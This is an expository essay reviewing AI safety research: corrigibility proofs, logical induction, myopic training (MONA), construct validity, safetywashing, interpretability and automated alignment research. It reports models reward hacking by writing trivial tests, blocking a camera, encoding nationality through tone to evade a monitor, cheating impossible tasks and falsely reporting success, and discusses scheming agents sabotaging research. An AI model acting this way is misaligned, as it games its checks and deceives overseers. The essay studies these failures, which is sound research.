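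Under this ranking, an agent should sacrifice any amount of task reward to keep its switch working, which settles what the word "otherwise" left open in 2015. Nayebi proves that the agent is exactly corrigible in a single round of a version of the off-switch game. For agents that act over many steps and create copies of themselves, he proves an upper limit on the probability of a safety violation, even if they have learned each function with an average squared error of ε. A reviewer should ask in which situations developers would measure ε, because a learned score for deference could be accurate on average but badly wrong in a few situations that a capable agent might seek out.

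Nayebi also proves that if an attacker can modify the agent in any way, no procedure can always determine whether the modified agent will ever violate corrigibility. For example, the modified agent might run some program and disable its off switch if the program ever finishes. Predicting what this agent will do requires knowing whether the program will finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can answer that question for every program. Nayebi shows that developers can still check safety efficiently over a limited number of steps. A proposal to verify any agent for all time therefore cannot succeed, but one to verify an agent for the next thousand steps might.

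*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines several of these ideas. "Non-Archimedean" utilities are values ranked like Nayebi's, so that no amount of a lower-ranked value makes up for a loss of a higher-ranked one. The paper treats the shutdown problem as a special case of an assistance game, the family of models that includes the off-switch game. It also makes "don't resist" mathematically checkable by requiring that the robot always have a better option than blocking a shutdown the person wants.

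### Logical induction

Corrigibility researchers have a list of requirements and several partial designs. "Logical Induction" (2016), from a group led by Scott Garrabrant at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, got further with a different list. It covers how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements that it can't yet prove or refute. Among other requirements, the probabilities should settle down over time, respect logic in the long run, reflect patterns in the evidence, and be well calibrated.

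Garrabrant and colleagues derived many of these properties from one criterion. They treated each probability as the price of a contract that pays 1 if the statement is true. The criterion requires that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

Suppose the reasoner keeps assigning a probability of 0.3 to statements like "this distant digit of π is a 7", and about a tenth of them turn out to be true. A trader could keep selling contracts on these statements at 0.3, paying out 0.1 and gaining 0.2 on average, without end. A reasoner that meets the criterion must therefore bring its prices close to 0.1, unless it finds a better way to predict the digits. Calibration follows from the ban on easy profits, so it doesn't need a separate rule.

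"Logical Induction" also gives an algorithm that meets the criterion. It simulates a growing collection of traders, limits how much each can lose, and sets prices at which their combined trades make almost no profit. It is far too slow for practical use, but its existence proves that the properties are compatible.

One attractive property had to be left out, which was becoming certain of a true statement about all numbers after confirming it for more and more of them. In 2013 Will Sawin and Abram Demski had proved that any computable method that does this for all simple statements of that kind will come to disbelieve some true statements that are more complicated. Without the proof, researchers might have spent years trying to add this property.

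Corrigibility has no comparable criterion from which all five requirements follow. Thornley's work comes closest in method, because he starts from a simple condition and derives the behaviour he wants. However, his derivation needs further conditions and doesn't cover subagents.

### Formulas that leave the hard word undefined

Mathematical notation can also make a restated goal look precise. Suppose a team proposes to choose a model's parameters θ to maximise Alignment(θ), subject to Usefulness(θ) ≥ 0.9. If the team hasn't defined the two functions, it has only restated the goal of making the model as aligned as possible while keeping it useful. A reviewer can apply the renaming test used for computer programs by replacing the function names with *F* and *G*. If nobody can calculate *F*(θ) for even a toy model, the notation has added nothing to the stated goal.

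In "Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship" (2018), Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt used the word "mathiness" for mathematics that obscures or impresses instead of clarifying. They complained that authors add theorems to lend authority to experimental results that the theorems don't support. One of their examples was the paper that introduced Adam, a widely used method for training neural networks. It included a proof for convex problems, which have no misleading local low points, but people mostly use Adam on problems that aren't convex. Other researchers later found that the proof was wrong. Adam still works well in practice, so a bad theorem doesn't show that a method is bad.

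Readers can misunderstand a correct theorem in the same way if they give its terms their everyday meanings. Soares and colleagues proved that utility indifference removes the incentive for "manipulative actions", meaning actions that leave the agent with less utility under its normal utility function and change the probability that its button is pressed. They warned that this doesn't define manipulation. An agent that takes extra trouble to make a new subagent safe may reassure its programmers and so make a press less likely. This fits the description, although the agent has done nothing wrong. The agent that builds an arm to press its own button is manipulating the outcome, but the theorem doesn't rule this out because the agent gains from it by its own calculation.

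They also assumed that "shutdown" was already defined, which they admitted was unrealistic. If an agent were halfway through constructing a building, stopping its machinery at once might endanger people nearby, but dismantling the building safely could keep parts of the agent running for days. They stated these gaps beside the theorems, so a careful reader can see what the mathematics covers. A later proposal that cited their result as proof that an agent won't manipulate its programmers would still have to define manipulation.

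## Building the mechanism and checking what was measured

Mathematics can show that a list of requirements is consistent, but not how a trained system will behave. Somebody has to build the mechanism, run it and measure what happens. A reviewer then has to check that the team built what it proposed and measured the property it promised.

Both problems came up in research on myopia. A *myopic* AI doesn't plan for the distant effects of its actions. An AI with a goal for next year may have a reason to deceive people today or stop them from switching it off, but an AI concerned only with its current answer should not. Researchers discussed this idea for years before a team at Google DeepMind turned part of it into a training rule.

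### Competing definitions of myopia

The entry on myopia in LessWrong's *Reduced instrumental incentives* (2020) uses Evan Hubinger's definition of a myopic agent as one that considers only how best to answer the question in front of it and ignores long-term consequences. This definition is hard to apply because a good ten-year business plan, for example, has to take long-term consequences into account. Either no myopic AI could write one, or "consequences" means only the effects of giving the answer.

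In a 2019 series of posts on the idea, Abram Demski worked from examples. One was the *stop-gradient*, an instruction programmers use to keep training from adjusting a network through a particular route. Another was the greedy algorithm, which takes the best next step without looking further ahead. He also included prediction, where a forecaster should fit the forecast to the world without trying to make the forecast come true. In each case, the system can influence some result but doesn't use that influence.

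Demski's examples of myopia can conflict. Suppose an alarming forecast would cause a bank run within an hour, and developers score the forecaster at the end of the day. A forecaster that publishes the forecast because publishing it will make it come true is greedy, since it considers only its next reward. But it is also fitting the world to the forecast, so it is myopic by one of the examples and not by another.

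A reader complained of having no idea what Demski meant by the word. Demski replied that he had been using it to draw attention to something he couldn't yet define precisely, and that every definition so far, including his own, seemed too hasty. This is a reasonable way to begin research, but nobody could have based a safety argument on a word used this way.

A more exact definition refers to time. Reinforcement learning usually multiplies a reward by a factor γ for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that is two steps away counts as 8.1, and with γ = 0 it counts as nothing. In *Open Problems with Myopia*, Xu and Hubinger (2021) called an agent with γ = 0 *time-limited myopic*. They also distinguished myopic training, in which developers reward only immediate results, from myopic cognition, which concerns how the finished system makes decisions. They wanted myopic cognition but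 admitted that nobody knew exactly what it was, and they thought myopic training might not produce it.

Their test case was a button that gives an agent +1 reward in the current episode and −10 in the next. Refraining from pressing it resembles deception during training, because the agent gives up reward now to get more later. A safe agent in this example should therefore always press the button. Xu and Hubinger found several reasons why even an agent that values only its current reward might refrain:

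- The agent may expect its predecessor to have reasoned as it does. If it presses, its predecessor probably pressed too, so it gets 1 − 10 = −9. If it refrains, its predecessor probably refrained, and it gets 0.
- The agent may not know where it is in the sequence. Suppose the penalty of −10 falls on every step after the thousandth, and the agent thinks it has a probability *p* of being there. Pressing is then worth 1 − 10*p*, which is negative if *p* is above 10%. Similarly, an AI unsure whether it was still in training might behave deceptively.
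- The agent may have the immediate goal of not pressing the button.

Xu and Hubinger pointed out that every sequence of actions fits some myopic goal. In Popper's terms, "the agent is myopic" therefore rules out no behaviour until somebody specifies the goal. They thought such strange goals were unlikely in practice.

One remedy they considered was a "dumb decision theory", under which an agent would never cooperate with its copies or doubt which situation it was in. But an agent might rewrite itself if it noticed that this decision theory was making it lose. A commenter thought that controlling an AI's beliefs so precisely would be about as hard as aligning it.

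### How MONA works

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, addresses the training half of the idea. It targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward in an undesired way through at least two steps that work only in combination. For example, an agent might disable a sensor and later exploit its absence.

Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts an agent's action at step *i* to increase

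*r*ᵢ + γ*r*ᵢ₊₁ + γ²*r*ᵢ₊₂ + …,

where each *r* is the reward at one step. If disabling the sensor at step 3 leads to a large reward at step 9, training makes the agent more likely to disable it. MONA instead adjusts the action to increase

*r*ᵢ + *A*ᵢ,

where *A*ᵢ is the overseer's approval, a prediction of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this prediction without seeing what the action leads to. Step 9 therefore can't affect what the agent learns about step 3, and the agent learns to disable the sensor only if the overseer thinks that disabling it is a good idea.

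Farquhar and colleagues proved a result about these incentives by drawing arrows from each action to everything it affects. An agent has an incentive to control a quantity if a path leads from its action through that quantity to a reward that counts in training. Such paths run through every later state and reward under ordinary training, but stop at the current step under MONA. One of the remaining paths passes through the overseer's approval, so the agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action.

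Critics of myopia had suspected that a short-sighted system could solve long-range problems only if something else did the planning. In MONA the overseer does it, so the agent's foresight depends on how well the overseer can judge a step before seeing its results.

### Three environments

Farquhar and colleagues gave both methods the same feedback in order to isolate the effect of the training rule. They used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, in two environments with two steps each, and a simple grid world for longer sequences.

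In the programming environment, the model first wrote ten tests for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the problem. If the problem were to decide whether a triangle is isosceles, ten correct tests whose answer is always "True" would get full marks, and so would code that always returns "True".

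In an invented example, a model's code would pass 60% of the tests if the model wrote a thorough set and all of them if it wrote a trivial set. The score for tests had a weight of 0.1, so either set earns 0.1 if its tests are correct. The total is then 0.7 with the thorough tests and 1.1 with the trivial ones, so ordinary training favours trivial tests. At the first step, MONA uses only the score for the tests, which is 0.1 either way, so it gives the model no reason to make them easier or more thorough. Any thoroughness presumably came from habits the model already had.

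Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training produced higher measured reward than MONA but worse code, judged by high-quality tests that the model never saw. Farquhar and colleagues had prompted the model to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve, and they believe this subtly affected its learning.

The loan environment tested whether a model would hide information from a monitor. The model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten text to accept or reject the applicant. The monitor penalized any mention of nationality. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right answer every time, and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time.

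Models trained with either method avoided the monitor's penalties almost completely. But the ordinarily trained models scored higher than should have been possible without using nationality, while MONA's scored about as high as possible without it. The ordinary models had learned to convey nationality through tone. For a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, the summary mentioned a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the experimenters changed only "Welsh" to "English", the summary warned of "very little disposable income". Changing nationalities throughout the data greatly reduced the ordinary models' scores but didn't affect MONA's, which is strong evidence that only the ordinary models were using nationality.

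The grid world contained two boxes, a hole and a camera. An agent earned 1 for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 per step, and the episode ended when the camera saw a box go in. Suppose an honest agent delivers one box in 10 steps and scores 0.9. An agent that first blocks the camera with one box and then delivers both might take 30 steps and score 1.7. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera, but the MONA agent didn't.

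The approval here came from a calculation of how good each position was for an agent that behaved as intended. When Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval, the agent needed to look further ahead to do the job well. Even with large errors, they found a planning distance at which the agent performed well without blocking the camera. This suggests that approval doesn't have to be perfect, at least in a small grid.

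They also tried a fourth environment, in which two agents bid in repeated auctions. They expected ordinary training to produce collusion and MONA to prevent it. The agents explored several ways to collude, including hiding their price limits in opening bids of 0.0001 or 0.01, but they settled on ordinary competitive bidding under both methods. Because there was no lasting collusion to prevent, the auctions are not evidence for or against MONA. Reporting them is still useful because they show reviewers that multi-step hacking doesn't always appear when researchers try to produce it.

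### What MONA gives up and what it leaves out

MONA earned less measured reward in the three main environments, as expected from a method that doesn't maximise total reward. But Farquhar and colleagues designed these environments so that the extra reward came from behaviour nobody wanted, so the experiments can't show how much useful performance MONA would lose elsewhere. Their example of a possible loss is "Move 37", which DeepMind's AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts at first thought it was a blunder, so an overseer would probably not have approved it.

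In theory, MONA would learn to play perfectly if the approval came from a perfect player, and it would do at least as well as an expert if the approval came from accurate estimates of how well that expert would do from each position. That guarantee doesn't hold if the overseer misjudges positions. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, because developers can usually detect and correct reward hacking before it does catastrophic harm.

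The source of the approval also affects safety. In another version of the loan experiment, a fixed copy of the model made the final decision, and the result was used as approval for the summary. The model again learned to convey nationality through tone, because this influenced the copy. A prediction market could fail similarly, because traders might notice the hidden signal and forecast a high reward without telling anyone why. If the overseer waits for the real outcome and uses that as the approval, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. A team's plan to "use MONA" is therefore ambiguous until it specifies where the approval comes from.

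MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take one step. In the programming environment, a model could write code that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. Xu and Hubinger discussed a harder case, adapted from Richard Ngo, in which an AI plans to write a novel full of pro-AI propaganda. A supervisor can't judge the propaganda's effects without reading it, but may be persuaded by it in the process. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to make steps small enough to evaluate accurately, but they don't know how small that would be for a strongly superhuman system.

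The experiments tested what Xu and Hubinger call myopic training, but not myopic cognition. Farquhar and colleagues note that a language model trained to predict only the next word can still write coherent paragraphs, so short-sighted training can produce behaviour that extends over many steps. They also accept that a model that acquired a "character" from other training might pursue hacks that MONA never rewarded. None of their experiments included a model that had long-term aims of its own or reasoned about its copies. Anyone who cites MONA as evidence that a system won't scheme would need a separate argument for those cases.

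### Construct validity

Psychologists have long had to decide what a test score shows about a property they can't observe directly. They can check a pilot selection test against later flying records, but they have no such record for an anxiety test. In "Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl called such a property a *construct* and asked what would justify treating a test as a measure of it.

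They answered that a construct gets its meaning from a network of claims that connect it to other constructs and to things people can observe. For example, a theory of anxiety might predict that people are more anxious just before an operation than a month afterwards, and that a calming drug makes them less anxious. If scores on a new test follow these predictions, psychologists have some reason to think the test measures anxiety. If the scores don't, the test may be bad, the theory may be wrong, or the experiment may have been a poor one, and a single result seldom shows which.

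Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske added a second requirement in 1959. A test should agree with other measures of the same construct, but not too closely with measures of different ones. If scores on an anxiety test depend mostly on how well people read, the test may be measuring reading ability instead of anxiety.

The hidden signal in the loan experiment was real, but the result is poor evidence that penalties from a monitor cause models to hide things. If the penalty had taught the model to hide its use of nationality, removing the penalty should reduce the hiding. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model still didn't mention it and still conveyed it through tone. The researchers think the model already tended to avoid the subject before this training.

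They also checked whether the loan hack really took two steps. They held the decision-maker fixed and found that the model first learned a hack that needed little coordination between summary and decision. Later in training, it found a better hack that needed coordination. Without this check, they would have been guessing that the hack was multi-step.

A reviewer can put the same kind of questions to any team that reports a safety score:

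- *What should change along with the score if it measures the property?* A team measuring honesty could predict that scores will fall when it trains a model to lie.
- *Could a system without the property score as well?* In the two-option shutdown scenarios, random answers would have done about as well as the model trained for POST.
- *Does the score respond when only the property changes, and stay the same when only something else does?* The swapped nationalities were a test of this kind.
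- *Does some other measure of the property agree?* Agreement between two questionnaires means less than agreement between a questionnaire and observed behaviour.
- *Does the score mostly follow something else, such as general ability?*
- *Which result would make the team stop using the measure?* If it would blame every bad result on the experiment, the measure can't fail.

### Safetywashing

In "Safetywashing" (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues examined how closely safety benchmarks track general ability across many language models. They used the word to mean presenting progress in capability as progress in safety. They collected the models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted mix of scores that best captures how the models differ, to give each model a single capability score. Finally, they calculated how closely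 each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the ranking by capability.

Scores on several well-known safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. The correlations were roughly 0.8 for ETHICS, which tests moral judgments, and for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Scores on others, including some tests of bias and sycophancy, didn't rise with capability. The correlation was strongly negative for WMDP, which tests for knowledge useful in making weapons, because more capable models had more of this knowledge.

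Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Ren and colleagues found that one measure of it, the Brier score, followed capability very closely, while a measure of calibration error alone hardly did. The Brier score is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability that an answer is right and *y* is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. Suppose model A always states 90% and is right 90% of the time, while model B always states 60% and is right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but A's Brier score is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09, and B's is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. A team that replaced B with A could report a large improvement in calibration when only accuracy had improved.

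They recommended that researchers report such correlations and develop safety measures that don't simply rise with capability. A benchmark with a high correlation may still measure something real. Better models may in fact hold fewer misconceptions, for example, though that would have improved without safety research. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark measures safety, since a list of random numbers would also have one. The correlations come from the models of 2024 and could differ among models trained in other ways.

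*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) later applies "safetywashing" more broadly, to the use of benchmarks and adversarial testing as proxies for moral criteria. This is a different complaint, because a benchmark could be independent of capability and still be a poor proxy for what people value. A reviewer who sees the accusation should ask which complaint the critic means.

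### A goal that its owners narrowed

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside neural networks. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes the field's ambitious hope of reading a network as people read a computer program. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested that looking inside models might let developers systematically block all jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards) and find out what dangerous knowledge a model has.

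Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a complete explanation of networks, breaking them into understandable components and describing how these interact to produce behaviour. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced on 3 December that the team would instead concentrate on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey reports that a complete explanation has proved difficult, while translating a model's internal activity into text is turning out to be feasible.

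Lindsey also argues that the nearer work has become urgent. Developers currently catch many problems by reading a model's written reasoning, but models are doing more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. People investigating such incidents need to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

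Turner and colleagues describe a technical obstacle to the older goal. A network may store more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, which is called *superposition*. Even after researchers separate the concepts, they can find strong connections between two concepts that are never active together. These connections do nothing useful, but someone reading the network like a program would mistake them for part of the calculation. Turner and colleagues were still working out how to recognise them in a single-layer model.

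The translation tools also have a validity problem. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trained one model to describe another's internal activity in words, and a third to reconstruct the activity from the description. Training rewarded accurate reconstruction, not true or readable descriptions, so the describing and reconstructing models could in principle settle on a private code. ARC feared that a reporter and its helper would do the same in the ELK contest.

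Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore looked for other evidence that the descriptions were accurate. The descriptions became more informative during training in all three models they studied. Some showed that Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested when it hadn't said so, and other methods supported this. Automated investigators with the tool were also better at finding what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. These are the kinds of converging evidence Cronbach and Meehl wanted, though they don't show that any particular description is right. Anthropic already uses such tools in its monitors, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

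Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) described a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress by experiment. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda said that Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected it was being tested had been an influence. The new approach relies on proxy tasks, so its results will need the same checks as any other safety score.

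Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, does not think the older goal is out of reach. Before Lindsey's announcement, he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the main evidence for superposition, some of which he had helped to find. He and his colleagues had found almost no neurons they could understand in the last layer of InceptionV1, an image network that shaped the field's early views. He now reports that ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, make 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of the cases he counted had one main function and only 2–4% remained unexplained.

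The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in this work during talks with Goodfire. Cammarata calls his view a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as "one thing". The percentages measure whether people can label individual neurons. Someone could know what every neuron responds to without knowing why the network deceived a user. If he is right, researchers can at least study networks directly without untangling them first, which would make the older goal more realistic than Lindsey's account suggests.

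The narrower goal is easier to evaluate, because a team can count how many known cases of deception a monitor misses. But it supports a weaker claim. A monitor that catches some hidden aims can show that a particular model is dangerous, whereas a complete explanation might have shown that a model had no such aims. Anyone who proposes to use interpretability to certify a model as safe still needs the stronger result, and can't assume that Anthropic's team will supply it.

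## Proposals that leave the mechanism for AI to find

Some teams deliberately leave the mechanism of their proposal blank. They plan to build AI systems that can do alignment research, then have those systems work out how to make more powerful ones safe.

Suppose a team writes, "We will use advanced AI to solve alignment." With "alignment" replaced by its definition, this is a plan to use AI to find out how to make AI behave as people intend, which only postpones the goal. Suppose another team writes that AI agents will invent training methods to make a model lie less and try each one on a small model. Staff will then score the small models on a test the agents have never seen, and the company won't use any method that does badly on it. This team doesn't know which method will win either, but it has described a procedure for finding one. A plan of this kind counts as a mechanism if it answers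 four questions:

- Which research tasks will AI do, and which will people keep?
- Who will check the results?
- How will the checkers distinguish good research from research that only looks good?
- What will the developers do if the research fails a check, or if nobody is able to check it?

Most of the debate is about the third question.

### Leike's case for delegating the research

In 2022 Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, proposed aiming for a "minimal viable product", an AI aligned just well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable AI. It wouldn't have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try many things in parallel. It also wouldn't need access to the open internet, or have to tell people everything it knew, as long as some of what it told them was useful.

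Leike argued that evaluating research is often easier than producing it. He found it much easier to judge whether an alignment idea was promising than to come up with one, so people could ask a model for a hundred ideas, or a million, and keep the best. He added that if people can't recognise a good proposal even with AI assistance, they will also fail to adopt good proposals written by humans. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike allowed for exceptions, such as signing your name, which is easier than working out whether a scribble is your signature. But he claimed that evaluation is easier than production in academic research, including alignment research.

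A commenter on the 2022 proposal feared the opposite problem, that people would adopt bad proposals too readily. The histories of philosophy and cryptography show that informal arguments with hidden flaws easily convince people. Putting an argument into mathematics doesn't fully solve this, because somebody still has to argue informally that the formal terms match what people care about. It is also unclear how reviewers would know when to stop looking for flaws and run the system.

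Another participant replied that recognising a good cipher is clearly easier than inventing one, and that the same is true of attacks on ciphers. The commenter gave AES, a widely used encryption standard, as a counterexample. Designing it may have taken a tenth of the effort that people had already spent learning which attacks a cipher must withstand. Even then nobody could prove that AES was secure, so people still couldn't fully recognise a good cipher.

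Both could be right, because evaluating a proposal can be easier than inventing one and still not be reliable enough. Suppose an AI writes 100 proposals, of which 5 are sound. A reviewer who accepts 90% of the sound ones and 10% of the others will accept, on average, 4.5 sound proposals and 9.5 unsound ones. This reviewer may be far better at judging proposals than at writing them, but about two thirds of the accepted proposals would be unsound.

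Leike said in the discussion that rejecting bad proposals matters much more than catching every good one, since an AI can always write more. Given 10,000 proposals, 500 of them sound, a stricter reviewer might accept 20% of the sound ones and 0.1% of the rest, which comes to 100 sound proposals and about 10 unsound ones. Leike thought it unlikely that people could reject every bad proposal alone, and he was counting on AI assistants to point out flaws that people would miss.

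A reviewer's error rate can also change with the author. Human researchers make honest mistakes, but an AI that developers reward for impressing reviewers will learn to make the mistakes that reviewers overlook. If the first reviewer began to accept 60% of the unsound proposals instead of 10%, only about 7% of the accepted proposals would be sound. One commenter suggested avoiding this by training the AI to imitate existing research instead of rewarding it for approval. Another thought the size of the problem depends on the subject, because checking is far easier than inventing in mathematics but hardly easier in subjects where everything rests on complicated judgments. That commenter put alignment research somewhere in between, with large differences among its branches.

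### Which research people can check

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith analyzed those differences in an April 2025 essay. He divides research into three kinds by how people evaluate it.

In "number go up" research, a clear measurement, such as how often a model flatters its users, settles whether the work succeeded. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, such as finding out why the model flatters people, researchers also have to interpret experiments, but they can test the predictions that follow from their interpretations. In conceptual research, people think and argue until they reach a view, and they never get to see the answer. Whether a company's evidence makes a good case for releasing a superhuman model is partly a conceptual question. Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly good record of evaluating normal science and a weak one in conceptual fields such as philosophy and futurism, where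 disagreements persist.

He also distinguishes checking an output from checking the process that produced it. Someone who can't follow a string theory textbook may still trust it because they know how its authors work. Researchers trust human colleagues in a similar way, since they can usually assume their colleagues are trying to get things right. With an AI they would need other evidence, such as from testing how it behaves on work they can check or examining what happens inside it.

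Carlsmith therefore proposes automating experimental alignment research first. Developers would use large amounts of it to improve their methods of checking, including debate and interpretability, and only then hand over the conceptual work to AI. This order answers the first of the four questions and is specific enough for a reviewer to challenge. The plan would be circular if building a trustworthy automated researcher required major conceptual advances that nobody could test and people couldn't make unaided. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that it doesn't require such advances.

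He also argues that this path is no harder than having people solve the whole problem themselves. An aligned superintelligence could do alignment research, so anyone able to build one could also build an automated alignment researcher. This shows that the automated researcher is at least as feasible as the superintelligence, but not that anyone can build such a researcher.

A reader objected that normal science also needs conceptual work, because experimenters often discover only by thinking that they haven't measured what they meant to. Construct validity is one such problem, and it makes the experimental part of the plan harder to check than Carlsmith suggests.

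Carlsmith wrote that automated researchers might not need long-term plans of their own, which would make them less likely to scheme. A critic could suspect him of describing a weak system when discussing safety and a strong one when discussing usefulness. He also handled this worry well. He told readers who share it to assume that the AI can make and pursue long-term plans and is ready to take over the research completely, and said that his analysis would hardly change.

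### Errors that nobody notices

In May 2026, four researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, three of whom had worked on the safety case for debate, argued that even this plan could go badly wrong. Anthropic has given a good deal of attention to the possibility that the AIs doing the research are scheming, because a misaligned model could sabotage the first important projects that people entrust to it. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) is about what could go wrong if the AIs are not scheming.

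Bowkis and colleagues describe a series of agents, each more capable than the last. Agent *N* and its human colleagues study Agent *N* + 1 and produce an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that the new agent isn't scheming. If the estimate is high enough, the company deploys Agent *N* + 1, which then helps to assess Agent *N* + 2. If the researchers realise they haven't found a way to align the next agent, the company can stop. Bowkis and colleagues are more worried about an assessment that is convincing but wrong.

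A task is *crisp* if experts can reliably agree on whether someone has done it correctly, as with a mathematical proof or the code for an experiment. A *fuzzy* task has no clear criteria for correctness. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. Hardly anyone can define exactly what makes a picture show a bus, but people recognise one when they see it. On other fuzzy tasks, human judgment is systematically flawed. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and then Einstein's theory of relativity changed their minds.

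Alignment research contains many of these harder tasks because developers can't safely give a powerful AI the chance to do great harm and see what it does. Instead they study proxies, such as honesty tests and weaker models, and judge what the results imply about the powerful AI. Physics recovered from decades of belief in the aether, but a company that overestimates an agent's safety may deploy it before anybody finds the mistake.

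Combining the evidence is another fuzzy task. Suppose researchers begin with a 10% suspicion that the next agent is scheming. They run ten experiments, each of which would expose a scheming agent half the time and never accuses an innocent one, and the agent passes them all. If the experiments are independent, a scheming agent would pass all ten with a probability of (½)^10, or about 0.001. The probability that the agent is scheming then falls to

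0.1 × 0.001 / (0.1 × 0.001 + 0.9) ≈ 0.0001,

or about 1 in 9,000.

But suppose all ten experiments depend on the same theory of how models think, and there is a 20% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case none of them can detect anything. A scheming agent would then pass all ten with a probability of about 0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 ≈ 0.2, and the probability that this agent is scheming would be about 1 in 46. A thousand more experiments based on the same theory would hardly lower that probability, so the researchers would do better to test the theory. Even if each of the ten papers is correct within its stated assumptions, anyone who treats their results as independent would be far too confident.

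Human researchers make both kinds of mistake. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect AI-written research to be harder to review:

- Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves those they don't.
- AI systems may make mistakes no person would make, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" where the model under test can see it.
- Copies of one model share the same training and so may share the same blind spots.
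- AI can write far more papers than people can read carefully, which puts reviewers under pressure to hurry.
- The best arguments about a superhuman AI may use concepts that people can't follow.

These proposals cite some current behaviour as a warning. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time when Anthropic gave it impossible coding tasks. In OpenAI's tests on such tasks, GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These figures show that models produce misleading work, but not that reviewers will accept it, because people can still catch many of these errors fairly easily.

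Developers could respond by training agents on tasks that people can check and hoping that good judgment carries over to the rest. But to find out whether it had, they would have to evaluate the work they couldn't check. They could also divide a hard judgment into easier ones, as debate does. Bowkis and colleagues think this may help, but some of the smaller questions will still be fuzzy, and existing methods assume that combining the answers is simple. Debate breaks a claim into steps of a deductive argument, whereas a safety assessment has to combine probabilities that depend on each other.

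### Testing the argument

Bowkis and colleagues claim that AI-written research will contain more hidden errors than human research. They support this empirical claim with reasons and examples rather than a measured comparison, but they propose ways to test it. Researchers could give agents the notes and code from a project completed after the agents' training data ends, and see whether the agents reach the right conclusions. Or one team could have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with AI assistance, tries to find them. If reviewers caught nearly all the errors in such trials, the argument would be weaker.

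Some of the five problems look easier to reduce than others. A company could have models from a different developer check the work, which should reduce shared blind spots, though models trained on similar data would still have some. It could also accept no more papers as evidence than its staff can read. But somebody has to choose those papers, and if an AI does, people are again relying on its judgment.

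A more basic reply disputes the claim that alignment researchers can't learn from failure. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes Leike, now at Anthropic: "We can evolve our mitigations and safeguards incrementally with our models." Companies have released many models, each somewhat more capable than the last, and have corrected problems along the way. This is good evidence about failures that people notice and survive. But Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with the first agent whose failure people don't notice or can't reverse, and a record of smaller failures doesn't show when that agent will arrive.

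Developers can also avoid the problem for a time by giving AI only tasks with clear measures of success. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The agents' score was the share of the "performance gap" that a method recovered. If the weak model gets 60% of questions right and the strong one would get 80% after training on the true answers, a method that brings it to 79.4% has recovered 97% of the gap. Anthropic reports that nine agents reached that share on one dataset after 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000, and did much better than human researchers had.

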